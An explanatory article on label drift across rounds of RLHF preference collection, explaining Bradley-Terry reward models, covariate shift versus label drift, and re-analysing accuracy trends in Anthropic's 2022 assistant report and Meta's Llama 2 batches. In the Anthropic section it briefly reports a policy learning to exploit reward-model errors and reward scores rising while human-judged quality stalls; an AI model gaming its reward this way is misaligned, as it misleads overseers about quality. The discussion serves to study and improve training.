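# Label drift across rounds of RLHF data collection

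## How preference data are collected in rounds, and what can change between them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI assistant on people's judgments of its answers. A developer shows a person two answers to the same question, records which one the person prefers, and uses many such choices to adjust the model. Many developers do this in rounds. They collect choices between the current model's answers, train a new model on those choices, then collect choices between the new model's answers. Label drift is a change between rounds in how people would judge the same pair of answers. It matters because older choices often stay in the training data, where they may no longer match what people would choose today. It is also easy to confuse with other changes that occur in every new round.

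### Comparisons, policies and reward models

The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy as mapping a prompt to a probability distribution over responses, so the same prompt can produce different responses on different tries. A comparison consists of a prompt, two of those responses and a rater's choice between them. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that a comparison can be useful even when both responses are wrong, because the rater has marked which one is less wrong.

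Raters are too slow and expensive to judge every response the policy generates during training, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to stand in for them. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward.

A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 usually supplies the link between those numbers and the raters' choices. If r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, then

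P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. If response a has a reward of 2.0 and response b has a reward of 1.0, the difference is 1 and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that raters will pick a about 73% of the time. If b's reward were 1.8, the difference would be 0.2 and the prediction would fall to about 0.55. Equal rewards give 0.5. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the difference.

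Training adjusts the reward model to minimize its average penalty across comparisons. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. With rewards of 2.0 for a and 1.0 for b, the penalty is about 0.31 if the rater chose a and about 1.31 if the rater chose b.

To test the reward model, the developer holds back some comparisons and measures reward-model accuracy, the share in which the model gives the higher score to the response the rater chose. Accuracy normally cannot reach 100%, because raters do not always choose the same way. If they pick response a only 73 times in 100, a reward model with exactly the right rewards will still be wrong about the other 27. The highest accuracy that any predictor could reach on a set of comparisons is the set's accuracy ceiling.

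### One round, and into the next

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) sets out the whole procedure as an algorithm. It starts with a policy already trained to imitate good example answers. The policy writes two responses to each prompt in a set, and raters choose between them. The developer trains a reward model on these choices. The policy then writes more responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting policy. This produces a new policy and ends the first round.

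In iterated RLHF, the second round begins when the new policy generates new pairs of responses and raters judge them. Wolf and colleagues list three options for training the next reward model: use only the newest batch of comparisons, use everything collected so far, or sample from every batch so that the total size stays constant. The developer then trains the policy against the new reward model, starting from the original policy, the latest one or a blend of earlier ones. The resulting policy generates the pairs for the third round.

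Preference data are collected in rounds because the policy changes during training while the reward model stays fixed. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how the policy's responses grow less like the first policy's responses, on which the reward model was trained. The reward model's scores keep rising while quality, as a human would judge it, stalls or even falls. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) adds that the first policy's responses mostly deserve low rewards, so the reward model becomes unreliable for the high-reward responses that a better policy produces. New comparisons of the current policy's responses supply the missing training data.

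According to Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, the leading training pipelines have moved to this repeated scheme. They stress that the current policy's behavior determines what the next reward model will learn from. Some change between rounds is therefore intended, and is the reason for collecting data in rounds.

Lambert describes a typical smaller contract with a data vendor, worth around $500,000, in which comparisons arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks. Buyer and vendor spend the first weeks narrowing down what they want and how to get it, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Batches from week one and week five may therefore differ for reasons other than a change in the model that wrote the responses.

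### What can differ between two rounds

Suppose a film service trains a predictor in January on Maria's choices between pairs of films, to predict which of two films she will pick. It is right 80% of the time in January and 70% in June. The occasion for watching a film corresponds to the prompt, the two films to the responses, Maria to the rater, and the predictor to the reward model. Several changes could explain the drop in accuracy.

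Perhaps the occasions changed. In January Maria was choosing for weeknights alone, and now she is choosing for a room full of children. The predictor has no record of what she picks for them. In RLHF, this corresponds to a change in the mix of prompts, such as more programming or medical questions.

As the policy improves between rounds, the responses that labelers compare can change in two ways that hurt the reward model. The new responses may be unlike those it was trained on. They may also be closer to each other in quality, so that labelers choose between them almost at random.

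The people giving the ratings may change between rounds. In *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, an analysis of more than 100 million Netflix film ratings, Koren (2010) notes that several members of a household often share one account, each with different tastes. Workforces of raters turn over too. Chaudhari and colleagues report that developers screen raters by how well they agree with one another and with experts, so the pool that finishes a project may be narrower than the pool that started it.

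The question raters are asked can also change between rounds. The same person may honestly name different films when asked "Which would you rather watch tonight?" and "Which is the better film?" In RLHF, the rater guidelines define the question. They are the developer's written instructions on what makes one response better than another, and Lambert describes them as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. The rating scale can change too. A five-point scale with a tie in the middle lets a rater call two responses about equal, while an eight-point scale has no middle and forces a choice. In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from the same course, Lambert says that the number of points and the option of a tie both change the data.

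Maria may also be tired and click on whatever comes first after an hour of scrolling. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) offers some evidence from image labelling, where mistakes can be counted because there are right answers. Each annotator labelled 200 images in a row. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but 18 annotators lost more than ten percentage points between the first half of the session and the second. These were exceptions, but comparing two long answers is probably more demanding than naming the object in a small picture.

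And finally, Maria may have gone off thrillers.

Any one of these could lower the predictor's accuracy from 80 to 70, so the drop alone does not identify the cause. *How to Sustainably Monitor ML-Enabled Systems?* (2024) recommends accuracy as a general indicator of drift because, where true labels arrive promptly, a single detector that monitors the errors will pick up drift of any type.

### Covariate shift, label drift and preference change

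The standard way to sort these changes is by whether they affect how the same item is labeled. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) uses X for the item to be labeled and Y for its label. P(X) describes how often each kind of item appears, and P(Y | X) gives the probability of each label for a given item. In a comparison, X is the prompt with its two responses, and Y is the rater's choice.

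Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. New occasions, films, prompts and responses are all examples. Label drift is a change in P(Y | X), so the same comparison would now get a different label, or the same label less often. A new rater, new instructions, a new interface, a tired rater and a changed taste can all produce it. Webb and colleagues give the example of a change in tax law, which can make a taxpayer non-compliant even though the taxpayer's attributes and everyone's opinions are the same. Preference change is label drift that occurs while the rater, the instructions (including the interface) and the care taken stay the same, as when Maria stops liking thrillers.

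Much of the theory of RLHF allows for covariate shift but not label drift. Xiong and colleagues assume a fixed "ground-truth" reward behind every choice. Wolf and colleagues use a large, unchanging model in place of raters in their experiments. Ackermann and colleagues correct for covariate shift by reweighting old comparisons. The weight on a comparison is the probability of seeing it under the new policy divided by the probability of seeing it under the old one. The chance that a rater makes the recorded choice is a factor in both probabilities, and it cancels because it is assumed to be the same in each. That leaves a ratio the developer can compute from the two policies without new labels. If raters would now choose differently, the two chances are unequal and do not cancel.

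Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, let the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula depend on the rater's state, such as attention and emotional strain. The data then reflect an average over the raters' states. If those states vary independently around a stable preference, they add noise that averages out with more labels. If a whole workforce spends months under the same pressure, the labels can be biased in the same direction, and collecting more will not help. The paper presents this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and does not show that any real dataset has this bias. It does show how label drift could be mistaken for a shared change of taste.

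Medical schools face the same problem, because when marks rise or fall over an exam day, either the examiners or the students may have changed. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, used data from an exam in which examiners marked video recordings in between live students. Some examiners marked a given recording early in their session and others marked it late. On a scale from 6 to 27, the recordings averaged 19.9 when marked early and 18.6 when marked late. The performances were identical, so the difference came from the examiners. However, there was no such trend across all the marks from the exam, most of which were for live students. The RLHF equivalent of the recordings would be an anchor set, a fixed set of comparisons that raters label again in every round.

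The exam result does not carry over directly to comparisons, because an examiner who takes 1.3 points off everybody leaves the order of any two students unchanged. Likewise, an equal change to both rewards cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The jump in Netflix's average rating that Koren reports, from about 3.4 stars to above 3.6 in early 2004, does not carry over directly either. Raters could become much stricter overall without changing a single choice. Comparisons drift only if raters become stricter about one quality than about another, for instance if they penalize padding more than before but errors the same as before.

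Webb and colleagues complained in 2015 that writers on drift used their terms inconsistently, and "label drift" still has several meanings. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) applies it to a change in the overall distribution of true labels. In comparison data, that would be something like a change in the share of choices going to the left-hand response, which stays near half if the display order is random. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024) also includes drift in manual labelling that depends on the task and on annotators' states of mind. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) uses "annotation drift" for what happens when people change, team members leave or someone alters the procedure. People who work with RLHF also use "label drift" loosely for any fall in reward-model accuracy on newer batches, which includes falls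 caused by covariate shift, where the labelling doesn't change at all. Here the term keeps its narrow sense of a different label for the same comparison.

Anthropic, in 2022, and Meta, in its Llama 2 report, both described collecting comparisons in successive batches. Ordinary records make it hard to tell how much of the change developers have seen between rounds is a change in preferences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk observe that preference datasets often carry timestamps but only sometimes identify the rater, and that they usually lack any record of workload, breaks or what the rater had seen before. Isolating preference change would require holding these factors constant.

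What a developer should do with old comparisons depends on what changed between rounds. Under pure covariate shift, the old comparisons are still correct but cover the wrong region of inputs. If the instructions changed, *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* recommends a procedure for converting data from the old standard to the new. If raters got tired, the newer labels may be worse. Old data may still be worth keeping if preferences changed, even though that seems to be the one case for discarding it. Koren tried giving older film ratings less weight, at various rates of decay, on data in which people's tastes had shifted over the years. Predictions were best with no decay, because much of the old preference persisted and the old ratings still helped reveal patterns across viewers and films.

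## Anthropic's 2022 report: lower accuracy on each later set of comparisons

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a chat assistant on three successive sets of comparisons. The final reward model, which the report calls a preference model, was right on 74% of the held-out comparisons in the first set, 70% in the second and 67% in the third. Anthropic released the comparisons, and other researchers have since examined them.

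### The three sets

The comparisons came from conversations in which a crowdworker, someone paid to do small tasks online, asked a model for help with anything that involved only text. At each turn the worker saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke harmful responses. Almost all comparisons from that task belong to the first set, so only the helpfulness comparisons can be followed across all three sets.

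Nearly all the responses came from models with 52 billion parameters, but the sets differ in how Anthropic trained the model or selected its responses. The first set, called base, has 44,000 helpfulness comparisons. Its responses came from a language model that Anthropic had trained to behave as if its prompt included sample dialogues with a good assistant. The second set has 52,000 comparisons of responses chosen by best-of-k sampling, which the report calls rejection sampling. The model wrote k responses, usually 16, and the worker saw only the one that a reward model trained on the base set scored highest. The third set, called online, has 22,000 comparisons of responses from RLHF policies, which Anthropic replaced roughly once a week for about five weeks.

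Each week, Anthropic mixed the new comparisons with the existing ones and trained new reward models and policies from scratch. It wanted more comparisons of high-scoring responses, which were scarce in the earlier sets. Because RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, Anthropic used several policies at once.

### From 74% to 67%

Anthropic trained a single reward model on comparisons from all three sets and measured its accuracy on each. The fall from 74% to 67% therefore does not come from testing an outdated model on unfamiliar responses, unlike the case of the film predictor trained on Maria's choices in January and tested on new ones in June.

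The online set supplied only 22,000 of the 118,000 helpfulness comparisons, so the reward model's lower accuracy on it could partly reflect the smaller amount of training data. But accuracy was also four points lower on the best-of-k set than on the base set, even though the best-of-k set was the largest of the three.

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole fall. The public test sets contain about 2,340 base, 2,750 best-of-k and 1,130 online comparisons, according to the re-analysis in *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024). If Anthropic measured accuracy on test sets of that size, the seven-point difference between base and online is about four times its standard error. The last drop, from 70% to 67%, is less than twice its standard error. Comparisons from the same conversation are also not independent, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

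These figures exclude the comparisons that workers found hardest. Workers rated how strongly they preferred a response, and Anthropic dropped every comparison marked with the weakest preference. So even in the online set, workers had reported a clear preference in every pair, and the reward model still predicted a third of their choices wrongly. If workers became more willing to report a clear preference between two similar responses, more close pairs would have passed this filter in later rounds. Outsiders can't check this because the public dataset records only which response the worker chose.

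Bai and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to improved responses, which are harder to tell apart. They found this encouraging because they thought it meant that collecting comparisons from new policies should eventually beat best-of-k sampling. Their evidence for the improvement is that the final reward model scores the best-of-k set higher than the base set, and the online set higher still. This evidence is slightly circular, because the policies were trained to earn high scores from earlier versions of the same reward model. But crowdworkers also preferred the RLHF policies to the original model in direct tests.

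A second analysis in the report points the same way. Bai and colleagues took only the pairs in which both responses scored above some threshold, then raised the threshold. The higher it went, the less accurate the reward model was. They give three explanations:

1. Telling sophisticated responses apart may be a harder task that requires a more capable model.
2. The training data contain few very good responses to learn from.
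3. Two very good responses tend to have similar scores, so the choice between them is closer.

All three effects could occur even if the workers' preferences stayed exactly the same. A developer might overcome the first with a larger reward model and the second with more comparisons of good responses, but the third lowers the maximum achievable accuracy. The report doesn't separate the three effects, and it would take a calculation to tell whether closer pairs alone could produce a seven-point fall.

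Sorting pairs by score also partly sorts them by date. Most of the report's experiments combined the base and best-of-k sets, and the high-scoring responses came disproportionately from the best-of-k set, which was collected later. If workers' standards shifted between the two, part of that shift would appear as lower accuracy at high scores.

The workers themselves seem to have found later choices harder. Anthropic tried having them review one another's conversations and found that choosing between responses became harder as conversations grew more sophisticated. Workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores from reviewers. Bai and colleagues give no figures, but this evidence supports their reading because it concerns people rather than the reward model.

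### Other things that changed

The workforce also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues expect that its quality probably improved. Better workers should have made the labels more consistent and easier to predict, which would have raised accuracy on the later sets. But Anthropic discouraged workers from repeating themselves, and Bai and colleagues suggest that experienced workers may have drifted toward more esoteric conversations, which would have made the later comparisons harder.

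A small change in personnel could have had a large effect on the labels. Early in the project, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic later relied on a select group of around 30 workers. About 15 of them came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and they usually produced 80% to 85% of the group's comparisons in a given week. If two or three prolific workers left or started working more, that week's labels could shift even if no worker's judgments had changed.

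Anthropic's researchers labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, when random choices would give 50%. Bai and colleagues suspect that this sample was harder than average, because the reward model's accuracy was also several points lower on it. Agreement could be this low even if the two groups had the same standards. If everyone shared the same tastes but picked the more popular response only 75% of the time, two people would agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). The sample came from the first two sets, so it doesn't show whether agreement fell over time.

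The instructions to workers also changed. Anthropic wrote to its select workers daily on Slack and discussed difficult cases with them. At what the report calls an intermediate stage, it sent them a message with advanced suggestions. Most were about what to ask, such as requesting a summary in exactly two bullet points, asking questions about a long document, or seeking help with harmless tasks that sounded bad, like making an angry, profane email friendly. These suggestions would change the prompts, which is covariate shift. But the message also told workers to ask for very short or very long answers and to reward the model for complying. A worker who followed this advice might now choose a terse response over a fuller one they would have preferred before, which would be label drift caused by the instructions even though the worker's own tastes had not changed.

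During the online phase, Anthropic let some workers edit responses. When a worker did, Anthropic assumed the edited version was better and stored a comparison between it and the original instead of the worker's choice between the model's two responses. This affected less than 10% of the online data. If it affected a full 10% of the online test set, and the reward model performed at chance on those comparisons, its accuracy on the rest would have been about 69%. Editing could therefore account for most of the difference between the second set and the third, but it would leave a five-point gap between the first and the third.

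Workers could normally watch a response appear as the model wrote it. Best-of-k sampling also changed this, making them wait for a finished response because the system had to score every candidate before picking one. Workers told Anthropic that these conversations took longer, and Anthropic raised their pay. The report has no evidence that the delay affected anyone's choices.

These results would be easier to interpret if Anthropic had used an anchor set. Bai and colleagues describe the usual method of quality control, in which researchers label a small "golden" set and send it to every worker, but they found it hard to adapt to open-ended conversations. They also tried measuring agreement between workers, and concluded that comparisons were "a moving target" because the models changed so often. An anchor set avoids that problem because its responses stay the same.

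### Crowdworker expectations and Elo scores

The report explicitly suggests only once, in a discussion of Elo scores, that raters' standards had moved. Anthropic used Elo, the rating system used in chess, to rank models by how often raters preferred their responses. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. The scale uses the Bradley-Terry formula in different units, with one unit of reward equal to about 174 Elo points.

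The Elo scores in the 2022 report were closer together than those that Askell and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had published for similar models in 2021. Bai and colleagues think the main reason was a change in how words were sampled from the models. They add that the workforce may have changed, or that there may have been "changes in crowdworker expectations", because by then the workers had mostly been talking to better models. Nobody at Anthropic measured the workers' expectations, so this last explanation is a conjecture.

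The conjecture also concerns the Elo scores of older, weaker models that workers judged late in the project, not the fall in accuracy, which was greatest on responses from the newest models. A general rise in strictness would not have changed the Elo scores. Exposure to better models could have brought the scores closer together only by making workers less sensitive to differences among weaker models, perhaps because all the weaker responses now looked bad. It would take an experiment to test whether this happened.

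A change in conversations can easily be mistaken for a change in raters, as another Elo test shows. Anthropic saved copies of the policy at different points in its training and had crowdworkers compare them. The workers' choices showed much smaller gains than the reward model had predicted, which might suggest that the workers no longer valued what the reward model had learned to reward.

However, the prediction and the test used different conversations. For the prediction, the policy added one response to the end of a conversation that other models had written. In the workers' test, the two policies being compared had also written all the earlier responses. When Bai and colleagues applied the same reward model to the workers' own conversations, a large part of the discrepancy disappeared. They then counted only which response the reward model scored higher, in case the sizes of its scores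 were misleading, but this made little further difference. A gap remained between the reward model's rankings and the workers' choices on the same conversations. Changed preferences could explain part of that gap, but Bai and colleagues favor another explanation, that the policy had learned to exploit errors in the reward model.

The online comparisons were the hardest to predict, but they were still useful for training. Anthropic trained one policy using the 44,000 base comparisons and another using an equal-sized mixture of about 15,000 comparisons from each set, keeping everything else the same. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. If the later labels had been mostly noise, replacing two thirds of the base comparisons with them should have made the policy worse.

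The experiment can't rule out a change in preferences, though, because such a change would also favor the mixture. Workers judged both policies late in the project. If their tastes had changed since the base set was collected, the policy trained partly on recent choices would match their new tastes better.

### What others have found in the public data

Anthropic's own figures come from a reward model trained on the workers' choices. Liu and colleagues instead used a fixed outside judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, which chose between the two responses in each test comparison four times. They excluded toxic, duplicate and empty pairs, and pairs on which GPT-4 split two against two. On the remaining pairs, GPT-4's majority choice matched the worker's 76% of the time in the base set, 68% in the best-of-k set and 55% in the online set.

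They also tested ten existing reward models on the cleaned test sets. Seven, including Starling-34B, the strongest of the group, had their lowest scores on the online set.

| Measure | Base | Best-of-k | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward model matches workers (Bai and colleagues) | 74% | 70% | 67% |
| GPT-4 matches workers (Liu and colleagues) | 76% | 68% | 55% |
| Starling-34B on cleaned sets (Liu and colleagues) | 80% | 79% | 74% |

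GPT-4's agreement with the workers fell by 21 points, to 55%, which is three times as much as the reward model's accuracy fell. Since GPT-4 was the same judge throughout, the comparisons or the workers must have changed. The workers still weren't choosing almost at random by the end, because Anthropic's reward model predicted 67% of their online choices, but GPT-4's judgments matched little of the pattern in those choices.

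There are two reasons to be careful with the GPT-4 figures. The prompt always listed the worker's chosen response first, so any bias GPT-4 had toward the first or second position would distort the agreement rate, probably most on close pairs. The prompt also told GPT-4 to weigh harmlessness equally with helpfulness, while the workers were choosing the more helpful and honest response. Anthropic's Slack message had encouraged workers to ask for help with tasks that sounded bad. On such requests, a worker might choose the response that did the task while GPT-4 chose the more cautious one. If the later data contained more of these requests, agreement would fall even if the workers and GPT-4 judged responses the same way as before.

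The Starling-34B result may be more informative. Liu and colleagues describe the cleaned sets as relabelled by GPT-4, which suggests that accuracy there means agreement with GPT-4's choices. That would also explain how Starling-34B could score 74% on a set where GPT-4 and the workers agreed only 55% of the time. If so, its accuracy fell six points from base to online with one unchanging labeller, so drift in human labels could not have contributed, and the new responses were harder for it to rank by GPT-4's standard too. The drop is close to the seven points Anthropic reported, but this could be a coincidence because the labels and reward models are different.

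Other re-analyses, which pool the three sets and usually include the harmlessness comparisons, suggest that many pairs were close and many labels uncertain throughout. *SEAL* (2024) classifies 78% of the chosen responses and 70% of the rejected ones as helpful. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) finds far more pairs of similar responses in Anthropic's data than in the other preference datasets it examines. When its researchers reversed some of the labels, reward models trained on Anthropic's data moved toward 50–50 predictions faster than models trained on most of the others, which they take as a hint that the original labels were already noisier.

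Estimates of how many labels are wrong vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that Cleanlab, a program that looks for likely labelling mistakes, flags 39% of the dataset's entries. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), Song, Watson and colleagues had an AI model judge a random sample of 1,490 training comparisons, each alongside a similar one with a conflicting label, and it found fault with about 15%. Three AI judges from different companies all agreed on only 48% of a sample of test comparisons, so many of these comparisons may have no right answer.

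Song and colleagues also trained a 2026 model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the public comparisons, and it correctly predicted 68.45% of the choices in the full test set. After they corrected or removed the labels that the AI judge had marked wrong, retraining raised this to 68.96%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's because the full test set includes harmlessness comparisons. Still, a model four years newer had accuracy in the same range, as one would expect if inconsistent choices limit accuracy more than weak reward models do.

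Song and colleagues' method could be adapted to look for label drift. It finds comparisons whose labels conflict with those of similar comparisons, and drift should produce more such conflicts between rounds than within a round. They did not split their results by set, but the public helpfulness data are already divided into the three sets, so a later analysis could.

There also seems to be no published study that trains a reward model on one of the three sets and tests it on another. Such an experiment would need few resources. A model trained only on base comparisons and a model trained on the same number of online comparisons could both be tested on the online set. The difference would show how much accuracy a developer loses by relying on old data, but it would combine the effects of unfamiliar responses and changed labels. Separating those effects would require asking people to judge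 the old pairs again.

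## Meta's Llama 2 report: fourteen weekly batches

Meta trained the chat version of its language model Llama 2 on about 1.4 million comparisons it collected itself, more than eight times as many as Anthropic released. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how these arrived in fourteen weekly batches and how the batches differed. It gives no table of reward-model accuracy by batch, so it has no direct equivalent of Anthropic's 74%, 70% and 67%. But it reports how accuracy varied with the strength of raters' preferences. From that, one can calculate how far accuracy would fall if the responses in each pair became closer in quality and raters' judgement stayed the same.

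### How Meta collected the comparisons

Each rater wrote a prompt and saw two responses to it, which came from two different variants of the model. Meta also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. The rater had to pick one response and then say how much better it was: significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/ unsure".

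Meta collected helpfulness and safety comparisons separately, with different guidelines. For safety, raters wrote prompts designed to provoke an unsafe answer and chose the safer response. Meta trained a separate reward model for each aim because the two sometimes conflict.

As the comparisons accumulated, Meta trained better reward models and used them to train five successive policies, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Newer policies generated responses for later batches, and Meta included some from the previous policy to check that the new one hadn't got worse. Successive rounds therefore shared some models but no comparisons, since raters kept writing new prompts.

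Meta held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing and pooled them into one test set for helpfulness and one for safety.

### How the batches changed

These figures from Touvron and colleagues combine the helpfulness and safety comparisons. A token is a word or part of a word, and an example is a prompt, any earlier conversation and one response.

| Batch | Comparisons | Turns per conversation | Tokens per example | Tokens per response |
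|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 4.4 | 547 | 159 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 3.7 | 604 | 163 |
| 9 | 127,235 | 3.6 | 675 | 215 |
| 11 | 136,868 | 3.8 | 812 | 251 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 4.3 | 1,008 | 259 |

The last three batches hold about 45% of all 1,418,091 comparisons, while the first seven together hold only 20%. A reward model trained on all the batches therefore learns mostly from recent comparisons. The test sets are balanced differently, with the last three batches making up only 21% if every batch contributed 1,000 comparisons. So if later comparisons were harder to predict, Meta's average accuracy would be somewhat inflated.

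Touvron and colleagues say the examples grew longer because Meta deliberately collected more conversations with several turns, but this can't be the whole explanation. The average conversation had 4.4 turns in the first batch and 4.3 in the last, yet examples almost doubled in length, so the messages must have grown. Responses became 63% longer. The explanation fits the period from batch 11 to batch 14 better, when responses hardly lengthened but the average conversation gained half a turn and examples grew by about a quarter.

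All of this is covariate shift. It could also have affected how carefully raters judged, since responses in the last week were roughly 100 tokens longer than in the first.

### Harder prompts by design

Meta also changed the prompts on purpose, following what it called a curriculum. It asked raters to write fairly simple prompts for the first model, then move gradually to more complex ones that would teach the model new skills. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta again made prompts more complex as the model improved for its next generation of models.

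To check that the prompts had become harder, Meta had models answer prompts from each batch and scored the answers with a reward model. Both the median and highest scores fell from batch to batch. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so training does little to make scores comparable between prompts. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on Meta's later social chatbots, found that a low average score was an unreliable sign of a hard prompt, because scores often reflected factors such as response length and the number of turns. Both of these also changed across the Llama 2 batches.

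However, Touvron and colleagues had three raters grade individual responses from 1 to 7 and found that the reward models' average scores rose with the grades. The scores probably capture some real difference in difficulty, since Meta had told raters to write harder prompts and they very likely did.

The curriculum's harder prompts could have made later choices either easier or harder to predict. A difficult programming question may separate two models that would both have answered an easy one correctly, which would make the choice clearer. But both answers may instead be long and plausible, with no quick way for the rater to find the mistake.

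### More choices between nearly equal responses

Over the fourteen batches, raters judged one response significantly better in a shrinking share of pairs and gave a growing share the weakest grade, "negligibly better/ unsure". Touvron and colleagues describe this increase as dramatic and attribute it to better models, which left raters choosing between two equally good responses.

Other results from the project support this. Meta's plots of reward scores show the worst responses gradually disappearing across successive versions, so fewer pairs would have had an obvious loser. Meta also sampled 25 responses to each of ten factual and ten creative prompts. The creative responses stayed varied after RLHF, but on factual prompts the model increasingly gave the same answer, even at higher temperatures. Two nearly identical answers make a close pair whether they are good or bad. Interconnects'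 *Llama 2*, a commentary on the report, also links the shrinking preferences to the model converging.

But raters also judge the strength of each preference, and they may not have used the four grades the same way throughout. A rater who has seen hundreds of pairs might start saving "significantly better" for the most lopsided ones. The share of strong preferences would then fall even if the rater still picked the same response in every pair. Newly hired raters might also have used the scale differently from the first ones.

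The reward model's accuracy on each batch could distinguish between these explanations. If the pairs became closer and raters used the grades as before, overall accuracy would fall on later batches, while accuracy within each grade would stay about the same. If raters only became more reluctant to use the stronger grades, the model would be right about the same pairs, so overall accuracy wouldn't change, but accuracy within the grades would rise. The pairs that moved out of "significantly better" would be the least clear in that grade but probably clearer than most pairs in the grade below, so moving them would raise average accuracy in both.

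Meta reports accuracy by grade only for all fourteen batches together, and it did not release the comparisons, so outsiders can't run this test.

A change in how raters used the grades would also have reached the reward model itself, because Meta used the grades in training. Meta subtracted a margin, m, from the difference between the two rewards in the usual penalty:

penalty = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

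In one version, the margin m was 1 for significantly better, 2/3 for better, 1/3 for slightly better and 0 for the weakest grade. If the chosen response has a reward of 2.0 and the rejected one has 1.0, the penalty is 0.31 without the margin, 0.41 if the rater called the chosen response slightly better, and 0.69 if the rater called it significantly better. A larger penalty pushes the model to separate the two rewards further, so a rater who changes grades but not choices still changes what the reward model learns. The effect was probably small, as adding this margin raised average accuracy on helpfulness only from 62.5% to 63.0%.

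### How far accuracy can fall with no change in judgement

Accuracy depended heavily on how strong the rater's preference was. Touvron and colleagues report these figures for the two reward models, each on its own test set:

| Rater's grade | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
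| All test comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

In the weakest grade, both models did little better than chance. More pairs in that grade therefore lower a model's average accuracy, even if its accuracy within each grade stays the same.

As an illustration, suppose that in an early batch raters put 30% of pairs in the strongest grade, 30% in the second, 25% in the third and 15% in the weakest. These are invented shares, not Meta's. The helpfulness model's average accuracy would be

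0.30 × 80.7 + 0.30 × 67.5 + 0.25 × 60.9 + 0.15 × 54.7 = 67.9%.

Now suppose that in a late batch the shares are 10%, 25%, 35% and 30%. The average becomes

0.10 × 80.7 + 0.25 × 67.5 + 0.35 × 60.9 + 0.30 × 54.7 = 62.7%.

Accuracy has fallen by 5.2 points, even though no rater would label any pair differently. With the same shares, the safety model's accuracy would fall from 75.9% to 68.1%. This drop is larger because the safety model's accuracy differs more between the strongest and weakest grades.

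Anthropic, which reported a seven-point fall, had removed the comparisons with the weakest preferences, but that would not have removed this effect. Without the weakest grade in either illustrative batch, the helpfulness model's accuracy still falls from 70.2% to 66.1%, because raters have also moved from the strongest grade toward the middle ones.

The calculation assumes that a given grade means the same thing in both batches. If raters had only become more reluctant to choose "significantly better", the shares would shift in the same way, but accuracy would not fall. So the example shows that closer pairs could produce a drop of this size, but not that they did in Meta's case.

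Low accuracy on close pairs could come from inconsistent raters or from a reward model that misses subtle differences. Touvron and colleagues report that raters agreed less often when responses were similar, which suggests that rater inconsistency is at least part of the cause. They found the same pattern when three people judged each comparison between Llama 2-Chat and its competitors. Agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on a statistic where 1 is perfect, and was lower when the two models were evenly matched, as Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT were, than when one was clearly better.

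Meta's reward model also did worse on Meta's own comparisons than on other people's. The helpfulness model got 63.2% on Meta's helpfulness test set and 72.0% on Anthropic's. Its training data did include public comparisons, but Meta's own made up a large part, so unfamiliarity can hardly explain the lower score. Two public reward models showed an even larger difference:

| Reward model | Meta's helpfulness comparisons | Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons |
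|---|---|---|
| Meta's helpfulness model | 63.2% | 72.0% |
| Open Assistant | 53.8% | 67.7% |
| SteamSHP-XL | 52.8% | 66.8% |

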